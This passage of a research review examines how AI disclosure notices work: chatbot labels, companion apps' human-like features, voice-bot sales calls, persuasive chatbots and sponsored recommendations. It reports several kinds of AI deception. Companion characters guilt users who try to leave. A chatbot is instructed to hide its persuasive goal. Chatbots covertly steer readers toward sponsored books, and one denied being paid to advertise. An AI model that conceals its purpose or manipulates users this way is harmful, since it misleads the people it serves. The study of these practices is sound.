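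The suggestion that the small type may protect immersion makes sense for Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters. It is a weaker explanation for Claude, which most people use as an assistant. Claude's designers may simply have seen little need to give space to something nearly every user knows.

A company can also check its own labels without involving users. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company's review of one of its features against Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. The reviewers found three cues that the feature was AI: a name that referred to a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon beside the name, and an opening message that warned about mistakes. They concluded that the feature complied, and the review took about two hours, including paperwork. They may well have been right, since three cues are more than many products offer, but the review established only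 that the cues were present.

Larger audits have examined labels on AI-generated posts, which are a different kind of disclosure from a label on a chatbot. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) studied Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All four platforms now add labels automatically, and they add a larger share of all labels than earlier audits found. Still, only 33% of the deepfakes experts identified on high-risk subjects had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

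The researchers also uploaded content from ten AI tools that carried standard machine-readable marks of its origin. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads, although the marks should have made them easy to recognise. The platforms commonly removed the marks after upload, which makes later checks harder. A labelling policy, even an automated one, is therefore poor evidence that users see a label.

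### Human-like details that contradict the label

A chatbot may be clearly labeled as an AI while the rest of the interface suggests a person, through a human first name, a photograph, or a typing indicator that pauses as if somebody were composing a reply. Each detail is minor, but users see them throughout the conversation and may read the label only once.

Rauh and colleagues looked for such details in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which they chose as the most-used companion apps. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app, from opening an account to cancelling a paid subscription. At least two colleagues then annotated the recordings for each app.

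They recorded 171 human-like features. The most common type implied that the character had feelings or other inner states. The next most common suggested it could act in the physical world, such as by going out for coffee. Paradot's profiles gave characters a job and a home city. Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done and thought while the user was away.

At least 67 of these features were part of the interface and 84 came from the model's messages. The distinction matters for responsibility because a company might say it can't predict every sentence its model produces, but its own designers build interface features such as profile pages.

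Linky had a more basic problem, which was that the researchers couldn't always tell whether a notification came from a person or an AI character. The app lets users chat with both. Users need a label on each sender, because a notice at sign-up that the app contains AI characters would not help much.

The apps also pressured users who tried to leave. When the researcher announced plans to delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that nearly half of companion apps' replies to farewells were manipulative, using tactics such as guilt and the fear of missing out. Flourish, an app focused on mental health, showed no such manipulation, so companies can build companions without it.

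Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single warning is enough for apps designed around long, intimate conversations. Their audit supports this concern but doesn't prove it, because they recorded what the apps displayed and not what users believed. A user can, for example, enjoy a character's diary while knowing that it is fiction.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues may have become so normal in the industry that designers overlook the ethical questions they raise. It proposes labels that disclose a chatbot's human-like features. Such a label could state that the character's job and city are invented. However, each label adds a notice that people may ignore, and outside role-play it would usually be simpler to remove the misleading detail.

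### Telling a considerate design from an evasive one

A company could reply that a discreet label respects its users, because people who open a chatbot app generally know what it is, and a large banner would insult them and waste space. An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives this some support. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label.

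The reply is strongest for a text chatbot with a familiar name, and weaker for a phone line with a human-sounding voice or an app like Linky that mixes people and machines. It also applies only to identity disclosure, since a user who knows that a companion is an AI may still not know that it is set up to sell subscriptions.

A company that believes it is being considerate by using a small label could test that belief by randomly giving some users a larger one, then asking both groups what they had been talking to and whether the label had bothered them. If both groups were equally likely to know what they had been talking to, and the larger label spoiled the experience, the small label would be the better design. If the larger label corrected even a few people's mistakes, the company would have to justify keeping the small one. The test should include children, new users and people several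 hours into a conversation, because an average over experienced adults could miss the people the label is meant to protect.

Intent is harder to establish, but a company's other choices give some clues. Rauh and colleagues found many screens where the "subscribe" button was large and the way to decline was a small "X". If a company also makes its prices hard to find, it probably didn't make its AI label hard to read out of respect for immersion. Where the law allows it, a considerate company could let adults who know what they are talking to shrink the label themselves, instead of shrinking it for everyone.

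Internal records would be even better evidence. If a company tried several labels and kept the one that the fewest people noticed, its motive would be fairly clear. Outside researchers rarely see such records, so regulators would have to ask for them.

### Whether bans on particular designs worked

The EU's experience with cookie banners is discouraging. The GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes as valid consent, yet more than half the sites in the 2019 audit still used them. A four-year study by Trevisan and colleagues of the older cookie rule, cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 49% of websites placed cookies before getting consent, and that the share of sites breaking the rule stayed constant throughout.

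These results show that websites did not comply promptly, but they don't show that bans never work. The 2019 audit covered a single point in time, soon after the GDPR took effect. In an earlier sample by Utz and colleagues, at least 57.4% of banners nudged visitors towards accepting, but that study covered different websites and counted different designs, so comparing the two can't show a trend. A fair test would inspect the same sites before and after a regulator started imposing fines.

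Companies can also replace a banned design with a legal one that has a similar effect. Pre-ticked boxes greatly increased acceptance on the German shopping site. The airline's dialog left its boxes empty and used the yellow button instead, and a similar button led more than half the students to accept everything. The airline twice changed how the dialog worked while Machuletz and Böhme were preparing their paper, so a regulator that banned one button design at a time would struggle to keep up.

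Researchers disagree about the remedy. Nouwens and colleagues want regulators to use automated audits and to hold consent software suppliers responsible, since five of them accounted for about 58% of the market. Machuletz and Böhme hesitate to recommend more specific rules and would prefer a standard that lets software communicate people's preferences to websites, partly because consent dialogs take up so much time.

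There is a strong case for starting with suppliers when improving AI notices. Many businesses use the same chat software, so one good default could improve thousands of chat windows. Article 50 already places the duty to inform users on the provider, which gives European regulators fewer companies to check than they faced with cookie banners. A standard based on results would also be harder to evade than a list of banned designs. California's Adam's Law moves toward such a standard by using the test of what a child is likely to notice and understand, which rules out pale type without a specific ban.

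## Customer-service experiments on telling people early, late or not at all

Companies that deal with customers by phone have a reason to keep an AI notice inconspicuous, because some people hang up on machines. Researchers have tested the effect of disclosure by having the same voice bot identify itself to some people and not to others. In one experiment, disclosure reduced sales by four-fifths. In another, it led some people to stop listening, but the researchers detected no loss of business.

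### Sales calls from people and a bot

The best-known experiment, Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a human worker or a voice bot. It was published before most people had spoken to a fluent AI. According to a student's re-analysis, Sisodiya's *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (2025), the calls were short, scripted offers of a renewal deal that lasted 24 hours. The deal was presumably a loan renewal, since the customers had loans with the company.

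Inexperienced workers called one of the six groups, proficient workers called another, and the bot called the other four. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, the bot never identified itself to one of its groups. It identified itself to the other three at the start, after the conversation, or after the customer had made a purchase, depending on the group.

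The bot that never identified itself as a bot sold as much as the proficient workers and about four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Identifying itself at the start, with the script otherwise unchanged, cut its purchase rate by 79.7%. On these figures, the bot that identified itself sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Sisodiya's charts show that many hung up within the first few seconds. *Machines vs. Humans* reports that the drop in purchases held after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so some customers evidently stayed on the line but still bought less.

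A survey after the calls suggested why. Customers rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. When the researchers used software to assess these qualities in the recordings, the undisclosed bot did as well as the proficient workers. They concluded that customers were reacting to the idea of a machine rather than to poor performance.

That conclusion is reasonable for a short scripted offer, where the caller seldom has to deal with anything unexpected. It would be less convincing for a clinic's triage line, where a patient may be right to doubt that a machine will understand an unusual symptom.

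Later disclosure reduced the loss of sales, and so did customers' previous experience with AI. But the group told only after deciding whether to buy provides little evidence about whether people accept a bot, because disclosure at that point could lose a sale only if the customer cancelled. The group told after the conversation but before deciding is a better test, although those customers had already heard the entire pitch.

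### Freight offers from a bot that says "uh"

A later field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller negative effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive a call from one of six versions of the company's voice bot. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the calls took place no later than 2022.

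In the plain version, the bot greeted the driver, introduced itself as YunYou's dispatcher, and asked whether the driver still worked a particular route. It then described a load and asked if the driver could take it. If the driver asked about the price, the bot said somebody would discuss it later. In the disclosed version, the bot first introduced itself as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics".

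To sound more human, other versions used interjections (such as "well" and "super"), fillers (such as "that, uh"), or both. The last version combined both with the disclosure. The table gives the results from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues, with changes in percentage points from the plain, undisclosed bot.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the order |
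|---|---|---|
| Plain, undisclosed | About 85% | About 35% |
| Plain, disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections and fillers, disclosed | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

With disclosure, the plain bot lost about one in eight of the drivers who would otherwise have responded. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's university, explains that drivers were more likely to hang up. Yet the share of all drivers who showed interest in the order didn't fall. The most likely explanation is that most of those who hung up would have turned it down anyway. Among the drivers who did respond, interest was 7.5 percentage points higher with disclosure than without it, which fits this explanation. The experiment could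 still have missed a drop in interest among all drivers of up to about 2.5 points.

Human-like speech reduces the drop in responses that follows disclosure, but doesn't eliminate it. When the human-like bot disclosed that it was an AI, the response rate among drivers was 5.5 percentage points lower than when it didn't, about half the drop for the plain bot. This left its response rate about level with that of the plain bot that disclosed nothing. Interest in the order was as high as when the human-like bot didn't disclose.

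Xu and colleagues found that drivers were more willing to share information with the human-sounding bots, including the one that had disclosed that it was a bot. They take this as evidence that human-like speech increased drivers' trust.

The bot's humanlike speech may have worked partly by weakening the notice that it was an AI. Immediately after giving that notice, the bot introduced itself as "the dispatcher" and hesitated like a person, and it later asked the driver to wait while it went to report the conversation. The Chinese phrase it used for itself literally means "intelligent customer service", which is less blunt than "I'm a machine". Response rates and interest in an order don't show whether drivers still believed they were talking to an AI by the end of the call. A future experiment should ask them, because a notice that drivers don't register hasn't informed them, even if it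 loses little business.

Outside freight, ChatGPT's voice now pauses, hesitates and says "umm", which a TechRadar reviewer found "incredibly annoying" in *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*. YunYou adopted the human-like speech after the experiment. Among 572 drivers whom the bot called both before and after the change, responses rose by 6.8 points and interest in orders by 12.4 points. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes on the platform could have contributed.

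### Why the losses differ so much

The 79.7% and 11% figures measure different things. Luo's team counted purchases and reported the fall as a percentage of the original rate. In the freight experiment, the share of drivers who responded fell by 11 percentage points. The closest equivalent to a purchase in that experiment is interest in an order, on which disclosure had no detectable effect. The results therefore differ more than the two figures suggest.

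One plausible reason is that the tasks differed. The financial company wanted its customers to commit to something that would cost them money. YunYou was offering drivers paid work, and they only had to say whether they were interested before a person took over the negotiation. Drivers might not care whether an AI or a person tells them about a job if a person will settle the price.

Other research supports the idea that people's reaction to a machine depends on what they are asked to do. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on their repayments. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers. Even when humans took over after six days, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment a year later. Because the study compared AI with human callers, it doesn't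 isolate the effect of disclosure, but it shows that an AI can be at a disadvantage when people are asked for money.

In other situations, people prefer to deal with a machine. Roddel (2025) reports research led by Jianna Jin, a marketing professor at the University of Notre Dame, which found that people buying embarrassing products such as diarrhoea medicine or acne cream preferred a chatbot to another person, even when shopping alone at home. A clear AI notice could therefore attract customers to a pharmacy selling these products. It might also encourage patients to call a clinic about something they would hate to explain to a receptionist.

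Familiarity with AI is another possible reason for the difference. In the 2019 experiment, customers who had used AI before reacted less badly to the disclosure, and the truck drivers received their calls a few years later. If familiarity explains much of the difference, customers should react even less badly now. But both experiments took place before most people had used modern chatbots, so neither shows how customers would react in 2026.

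The two experiments also differ in their customers, their bots and the wording of the disclosure, so we can't tell from them how much each difference matters. To find out, researchers could have one bot make both kinds of call, one offering paid work and one selling a loan, and randomly vary the disclosure in each.

### When customers ask for help

Both experiments used unsolicited calls, so the results may differ when the customer starts the conversation, as a patient ringing a clinic does. *Feeling or thinking?* (He and Huang, 2026) compared early and late notices in online education, and the early notice did better.

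In their experiment, 120 participants in China imagined preparing for a university English test and asking a vocabulary app's assistant for help. They read screenshots of a scripted conversation. In half the groups the assistant was analytical, comparing options and making recommendations, and in the others it was emotional, offering reassurance and encouragement. A notice saying that the assistant was an AI and that human help was available appeared at either the beginning or the end.

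| Style of assistant | Aversion with early notice | Aversion with late notice | Perceived intelligence with early notice | Perceived intelligence with late notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 1.72 | 2.31 | 5.98 | 5.31 |
| Emotional | 4.09 | 5.50 | 3.79 | 2.15 |

Higher scores mean more aversion or more perceived intelligence. People disliked both assistants less, and thought them more intelligent, when the notice came first. The difference was larger for the emotional assistant. Perhaps reassurance seems insincere once people learn that it came from a machine, while a comparison of study methods is just as useful whoever wrote it.

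This is the opposite of what happened on the sales calls, where an early notice made the bot seem less knowledgeable. However, the evidence is much weaker. Participants imagined needing help, and the researchers measured opinions instead of behaviour. Because the notice also mentioned human support, people who saw it early may simply have been glad that they could reach a person. There was no group without a notice. Some of the statistics are also hard to reconcile. For example, the gap in aversion between the two assistants was wider with the late notice, but the paper reports a much smaller test statistic for it.

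He and Huang cite several other studies in which the best timing depended on the service. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that people were more satisfied with a notice before the conversation in services with a lot of customer contact, while a notice afterwards suited services with little contact. Li, Zhang and Chang (2025) found that disclosing a chatbot's identity in advance affected how much customers tolerated its later failures. Li, Han and Yuan (2026) report that customers may distort what they tell the company when they know an AI is handling their complaint.

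These results undermine the general advice to disclose late, which is based largely on one sales experiment. They don't suggest that any one time is commercially best for every business.

### When somebody else reveals the AI

A company that delays disclosure usually assumes it will control when customers find out. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had written them.

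Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited each message. Others saw no label, or one denying that AI was involved. The late-disclosure group read all four messages without a label, then read in the survey that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI for messages like these and had chosen not to disclose it.

The early label made the messages slightly less credible, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and people learned less from them. Judging by the statistical model, this appears to be a 17% fall in the odds of answering a question correctly, rather than 17% less learning, as Long and colleagues describe it. Participants answered an average of 6.32 out of eight questions correctly, so the loss is only about a quarter of a question.

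The late revelation did more damage to the CDC itself. Participants who got it rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy than those given the early label, and also less transparent. The late revelation couldn't have reduced learning, because it came after participants had answered the questions.

This doesn't prove that late disclosure by a company would be equally harmful. The participants learned from the press about a deliberate decision to hide the AI, whereas a company whose bot ends a call with "By the way, I'm an AI" at least discloses it voluntarily. The experiment also concerned written posts, not conversations. It is better evidence about getting caught than about timing, but a company that plans to disclose late, or never, has to consider that risk.

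### Cooperation and the chance to decide

Late disclosure can help people judge a useful machine fairly, and sales figures measure that benefit. But it also takes away people's chance to decide whether to deal with a machine at all, which sales figures don't measure.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to tell customers that they are talking to a bot. If Luo and colleagues are right, customers were rejecting a bot that did the job as well as a proficient worker. Customers who hang up on a competent bot may wait longer to speak to a less helpful person. If they are told later in the call, they can judge the bot by its performance and still find out what it was. Luo also argued, in the INFORMS press release, that bots save customers hassle and could make products cheaper by reducing labour costs. A patient whose call only confirms an appointment time loses very little by learning at the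 end that the voice was an AI.

The case for telling people first is stronger when they have more at stake. A customer may want to know before giving personal details, accepting a loan or describing symptoms. Customers can also have good reason to prefer a person. In a survey of 400 people about recent customer-service episodes, *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) found that chatbots were quicker to reach but less likely to resolve the request. Customers need to know which one they have reached to decide whether their problem is simple enough for a chatbot or worth the wait for a person.

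Late disclosure also lets the company decide whether its bot is good enough that customers don't need a choice about talking to it. A company that earns money from the call isn't well placed to decide that.

More sales don't necessarily mean customers are better off. The undisclosed bot sold four times as many renewals as inexperienced workers, but the experiment doesn't show that those customers needed a renewal. Some of the people who refused after the early disclosure may have been right to refuse, even though their reason was poor. To measure the benefit to customers, researchers would have to follow them for months and compare how many regretted buying with how many regretted refusing.

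Telling callers early that a bot is an AI doesn't always conflict with getting them to give it a fair chance. The notice can include a reason to stay on the line, such as a shorter wait, and an easy way to reach a person, as in the notice that He and Huang used. A clinic's bot could say, "I'm an AI. I can book your appointment now, or you can say 'reception' and wait for a colleague." Researchers could test whether this kind of notice loses fewer callers than a bare announcement.

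### Why voluntary disclosure tends to fade

Suppose two lenders use identical bots, and each would sell 100 loans a day without disclosure. If one lender identifies the bot at the start of every call and loses sales at the rate in the 2019 experiment, it will sell about 20. Its managers will have to justify the roughly 80 lost sales to shareholders, even if they believe in honesty. The lender that doesn't disclose gains an advantage without a better product or a lower price.

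Even a smaller loss gives companies a reason not to disclose. In the freight experiment, the bot that got the most responses sounded human and disclosed nothing. According to the UNC article, even a small fall in responses could cost a large industry enormous sums. A manager who looked only at response rates would remove the notice, although the data on interest in orders suggest the company would gain little by it.

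Companies are most likely to disclose voluntarily when doing so hurts their business least. A pharmacy selling acne cream might advertise its chatbot because customers prefer one. Luo suggested that marketers use the results to target particular groups of customers, and those with AI experience are an obvious choice. Companies would then be least likely to notify people who object to talking to a machine, although those people have the most use for a notice.

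Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) reports that, a few months after the study appeared, Luo thought disclosed chatbots were "not going anywhere currently", although many people expected chatbots to replace workers. A company can improve its bot until customers accept it, but hiding the bot is quicker.

EU law now requires companies to identify a bot at the start of a conversation, unless it is obvious that the customer is dealing with one. When every lender must do this, an honest lender no longer loses customers to a rival that hides its bot. Companies would still lose some sales to people who dislike machines, but they could compete to win those people back with better bots, quicker access to staff, or lower prices. Customers who know that a machine is doing the work are also in a better position to ask for a share of the savings on labour.

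A disclosure rule has to cover all competing companies and specify when they must disclose. California's Assembly Bill 1609 does neither fully, because it exempts smaller competitors and sets no deadline for the notice. A large company could try to comply by disclosing near the end of the conversation, when the 2019 experiment suggests disclosure costs less.

Even a complete disclosure rule would not deter companies that already break the law. Sixth Tone's *Authorities target loan agencies over AI-driven phone harassment* describes Chinese loan agencies whose AI callers imitated banks and reputable lending platforms. One Shanghai agency had bought nearly 40,000 sets of personal data for the equivalent of $396. An agency that pretends to be a bank is unlikely to admit that its caller is a machine, so regulators would have to find these calls themselves or require phone networks and AI suppliers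 to help block them.

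## Experiments on disclosing identity, purpose, advertising and limits

The bots in the customer-service experiments disclosed only that they were machines. A person who knows this may still not know that the machine is trying to change their mind, that a company has paid for its recommendations, or that it often makes mistakes. Researchers have tested notices about each of these, and some had much larger effects than others.

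### One persuasive chatbot and three notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports the most direct comparison. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect. Participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers used 60 proposals on which chatbots had changed many people's minds in an earlier experiment. They introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

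The chatbot's system prompt instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the accompanying notice differed.

| Group | Before the chat | During the chat | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that the other party was an AI chatbot and not a person | A banner above and below the messages, repeating this | 13.1 points |
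| AI label and purpose | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, part of its instructions word for word, and the fact that it had orders to hide its goal | A banner stating that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no detectable difference, while the notice about purpose cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test, because finding no effect doesn't prove that there is none. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. Their results were precise enough to rule out anything larger. The best estimate of the label's effect was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more. (This estimate is smaller than the gap between 12.6 and 13.1 because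 the statistical model adjusts for other differences, such as the issue discussed.) Even if the label reduced persuasion by 2 points, about five-sixths of the chatbot's influence would remain.

### A label that tells people what they already know

Nearly everyone noticed the label, so inattention doesn't explain why it failed. Afterwards, 97.8% of those shown only the AI label remembered it. Some may have been guessing, since 29.5% of the group without a notice also reported remembering a label. But even if 29.5% of the label group would have reported one regardless, about 97% of the others must have remembered it.

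People noticed and understood the label, but it gave them little new information for judging the chatbot's arguments, because 98% to 99% knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

In other settings, many people don't know they are talking to an AI. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which American women texted with HeartBot, a chatbot that teaches people about heart attacks. HeartBot introduced itself by name but never explicitly said it was an AI. Of the 92 women who completed the study, 31 (34%) thought they had been texting a person.

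HeartBot sent messages the researchers had written by hand, including some empathetic replies, and lacked the fluency of a modern chatbot. Recent experience with chatbots didn't seem to help much in recognizing it. Among women who had used a chatbot in the previous month, 32% took HeartBot for a person, compared with 36% of the others. The only factor that predicted the mistake was how human the messages had seemed, but believing they were texting a person may have made women remember the messages as more human.

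The 34% figure is rough. The women answered four to six weeks after a conversation that lasted 13 minutes on average, and they had to choose between "human" and "artificial agent", so some were probably guessing. The conversations also took place around the end of 2023, when fewer people had talked to an AI. Suzuki and colleagues sensibly recommend explicit and repeated disclosure in health care, but none of the women received such disclosure, so the study can't show how many mistakes it would have prevented.

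The clinic's phone line is more like HeartBot than like the political chatbot, because disclosing its identity could correct a mistaken belief for many callers. In the political experiment, disclosure could have done so for only one or two people in a hundred.

Correcting that belief can affect how much people trust what they hear. In an experiment reported in *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 1,059 German adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a scientist or a chatbot. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of seven and the chatbot's at 5.11. But a change in trust doesn't necessarily change how persuasive a conversation is. Boissin and colleagues, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that dialogue was similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Disclosing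 identity may therefore do little to protect people from persuasion, even when they need the disclosure to know what they are talking to.

### Why knowing the purpose makes people resist

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of the longer notice with Friestad and Wright's 1994 theory. People build up persuasion knowledge, an understanding of how and why others try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge and judge what they hear differently. For example, a shopper may accept "this is our most popular model" as a useful fact, but if they learn that the assistant earns a commission, they may wonder why the assistant mentioned it and what the other models are like.

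On this theory, a notice should make people more resistant only if it reveals an intention they hadn't already recognised. "This is an AI" doesn't reveal an intention, because an AI can be trying to persuade, inform or book an appointment.

The results fit the theory. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who also saw the purpose were more aware afterwards that somebody had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative and mentally argued with the chatbot more. They didn't become significantly angrier, and anger was low in every group. They didn't cut the conversation short either, writing 3.4 messages on average compared with 3.0 for people who saw no notice.

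This doesn't prove that recognising persuasion caused the resistance. The researchers asked whether people had recognised it only after they gave their final opinion on the policy, and this wasn't one of the measures the researchers had committed to base their conclusions on.

All three groups had a clue to the chatbot's purpose, because the researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign. Stating the purpose outright still halved the effect. A company therefore can't assume that users will infer its chatbot's purpose from the name of the organisation running it.

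The experiment can't show which part of the longer notice mattered, because people learned the chatbot's goal, its methods and its orders to conceal the goal all at once. The secrecy may have put them off more than the goal itself. To find out, the researchers would need further groups that each saw only one of these facts.

The conditions also made the notice more likely to work. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, they saw it only once, and nothing else competed for their attention. If every campaign used such a card, people would probably get used to it and it would have less effect. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a card quit before the chat began, but the researchers were paying them to take part. Real users could leave as soon as they saw the card.

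The study covered one model and one style of argument, on issues where people are fairly easy to persuade, though the reduction appeared in both the more and the less persuadable half of those issues. The chatbot was also not told which notice people had seen. A real campaign could tell its chatbot about the notice and have it reassure people, perhaps by claiming that it only wants to share the facts.

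### Advertisements in chatbot answers

Advertising gives a chatbot a purpose that can conflict with the user's. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, reported in May that OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT and promising that they wouldn't alter its replies. Tang and Shin had already helped test a chatbot in which ads altered the replies.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use it for everyday tasks such as planning meals. Some participants got answers without advertisements, some got unlabelled advertisements, and some got advertisements with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. The researchers based the link on Google's label for search advertisements.

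Most people in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot mentioned the education sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. In a teacher's cover letter, the chatbot added a sentence about using Canva, a design tool, to create classroom materials.

About half the people who had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked it. Roughly 18 people across the experiment asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise and complained that it had said no. People evidently expected to find this out by asking, so honest answers might have reached more of them than the link did.

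With GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models tested, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered these ratings and made people less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. Each version had only about 30 users, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but they give a company that sells advertising a reason to make the label hard to notice.

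People may think less of a chatbot and still make the same choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have been no better or worse than the others on average.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
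|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels doubled people's accuracy in naming the promoted books, but 55.5% of people still picked one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of no effect than the equivalence test on the AI label, because the figures are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the group with labels a few weeks after the group without them. Still, even a 12-point fall would have left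 the chatbot with a great deal of influence.

This result weakens the claim that disclosing a purpose always halves persuasion. The chatbot kept most of its influence even though participants knew in advance that it would promote certain books. However, they had less reason to resist than the people in the UK experiment, who were deciding whether to support a public policy, because a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as any other.

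The labels also revealed little about how the chatbot persuaded people. It praised the sponsored books, but it also added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Discouraging people from choosing the other books in these ways was most closely associated with their choosing a sponsored one. Readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the description of the next is slanted. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

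Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, and a result from the end of the experiment supports this. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained how the chatbot had steered them. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along, so they had apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

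A better notice might state that the assistant has instructions to make sponsored books sound better than the rest. Another option is to flag the tactic when the assistant uses it.

### Warnings about mistakes and training data

Many chatbots permanently display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is accurate but too general to help people decide which answers to check.

Greussing and colleagues tested a similar warning on 508 German adults in October 2023, before their comparison with a scientist. Participants imagined helping a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen with nanoparticles, and read a conversation with a fictitious chatbot called ChatAI. Half first saw a disclaimer that the sources of the chatbot's training data were unknown, which might reduce the quality of its information.

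The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the disclaimer.

Inattention was part of the problem, since 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. But the disclaimer had no significant effect among those who passed either. Greussing and colleagues suggest it may have been too generic, and cite research in which specific warnings worked better.

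The chatbot's answers in this experiment were correct, however, so a disclaimer that made people reject them would have done harm. A good warning should lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, and measuring that requires testing it on both.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with an indication of the chatbot's confidence, some with information about sources, and some with neither. These indicators had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. That is to be expected, because people who know whether an answer is correct no longer need an indicator. In everyday use, though, people often never find out, so their first impression may be the only one they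 form.

In interviews, eight chatbot users interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A notice intended to encourage checking could therefore have discouraged her from checking.

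Noticing mistakes doesn't necessarily make people distrust the system either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), false claims persuaded people less than true ones did. But when nobody confirmed which claims were false, people whose assistant kept making false claims ended up trusting it as much as others trusted a helpful one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own view, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

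This is a reason for a clinic to tell patients about particular errors. If staff find that the AI recorded the wrong medicine, telling the patient about it should help more than a standing reminder that AI can be wrong.

### Short and detailed notices

Trust ratings can miss some of a notice's effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups earlier research by whether it focused on scepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) or reliance (depending on it). A notice might lead people to check answers more without making them think less of the source.

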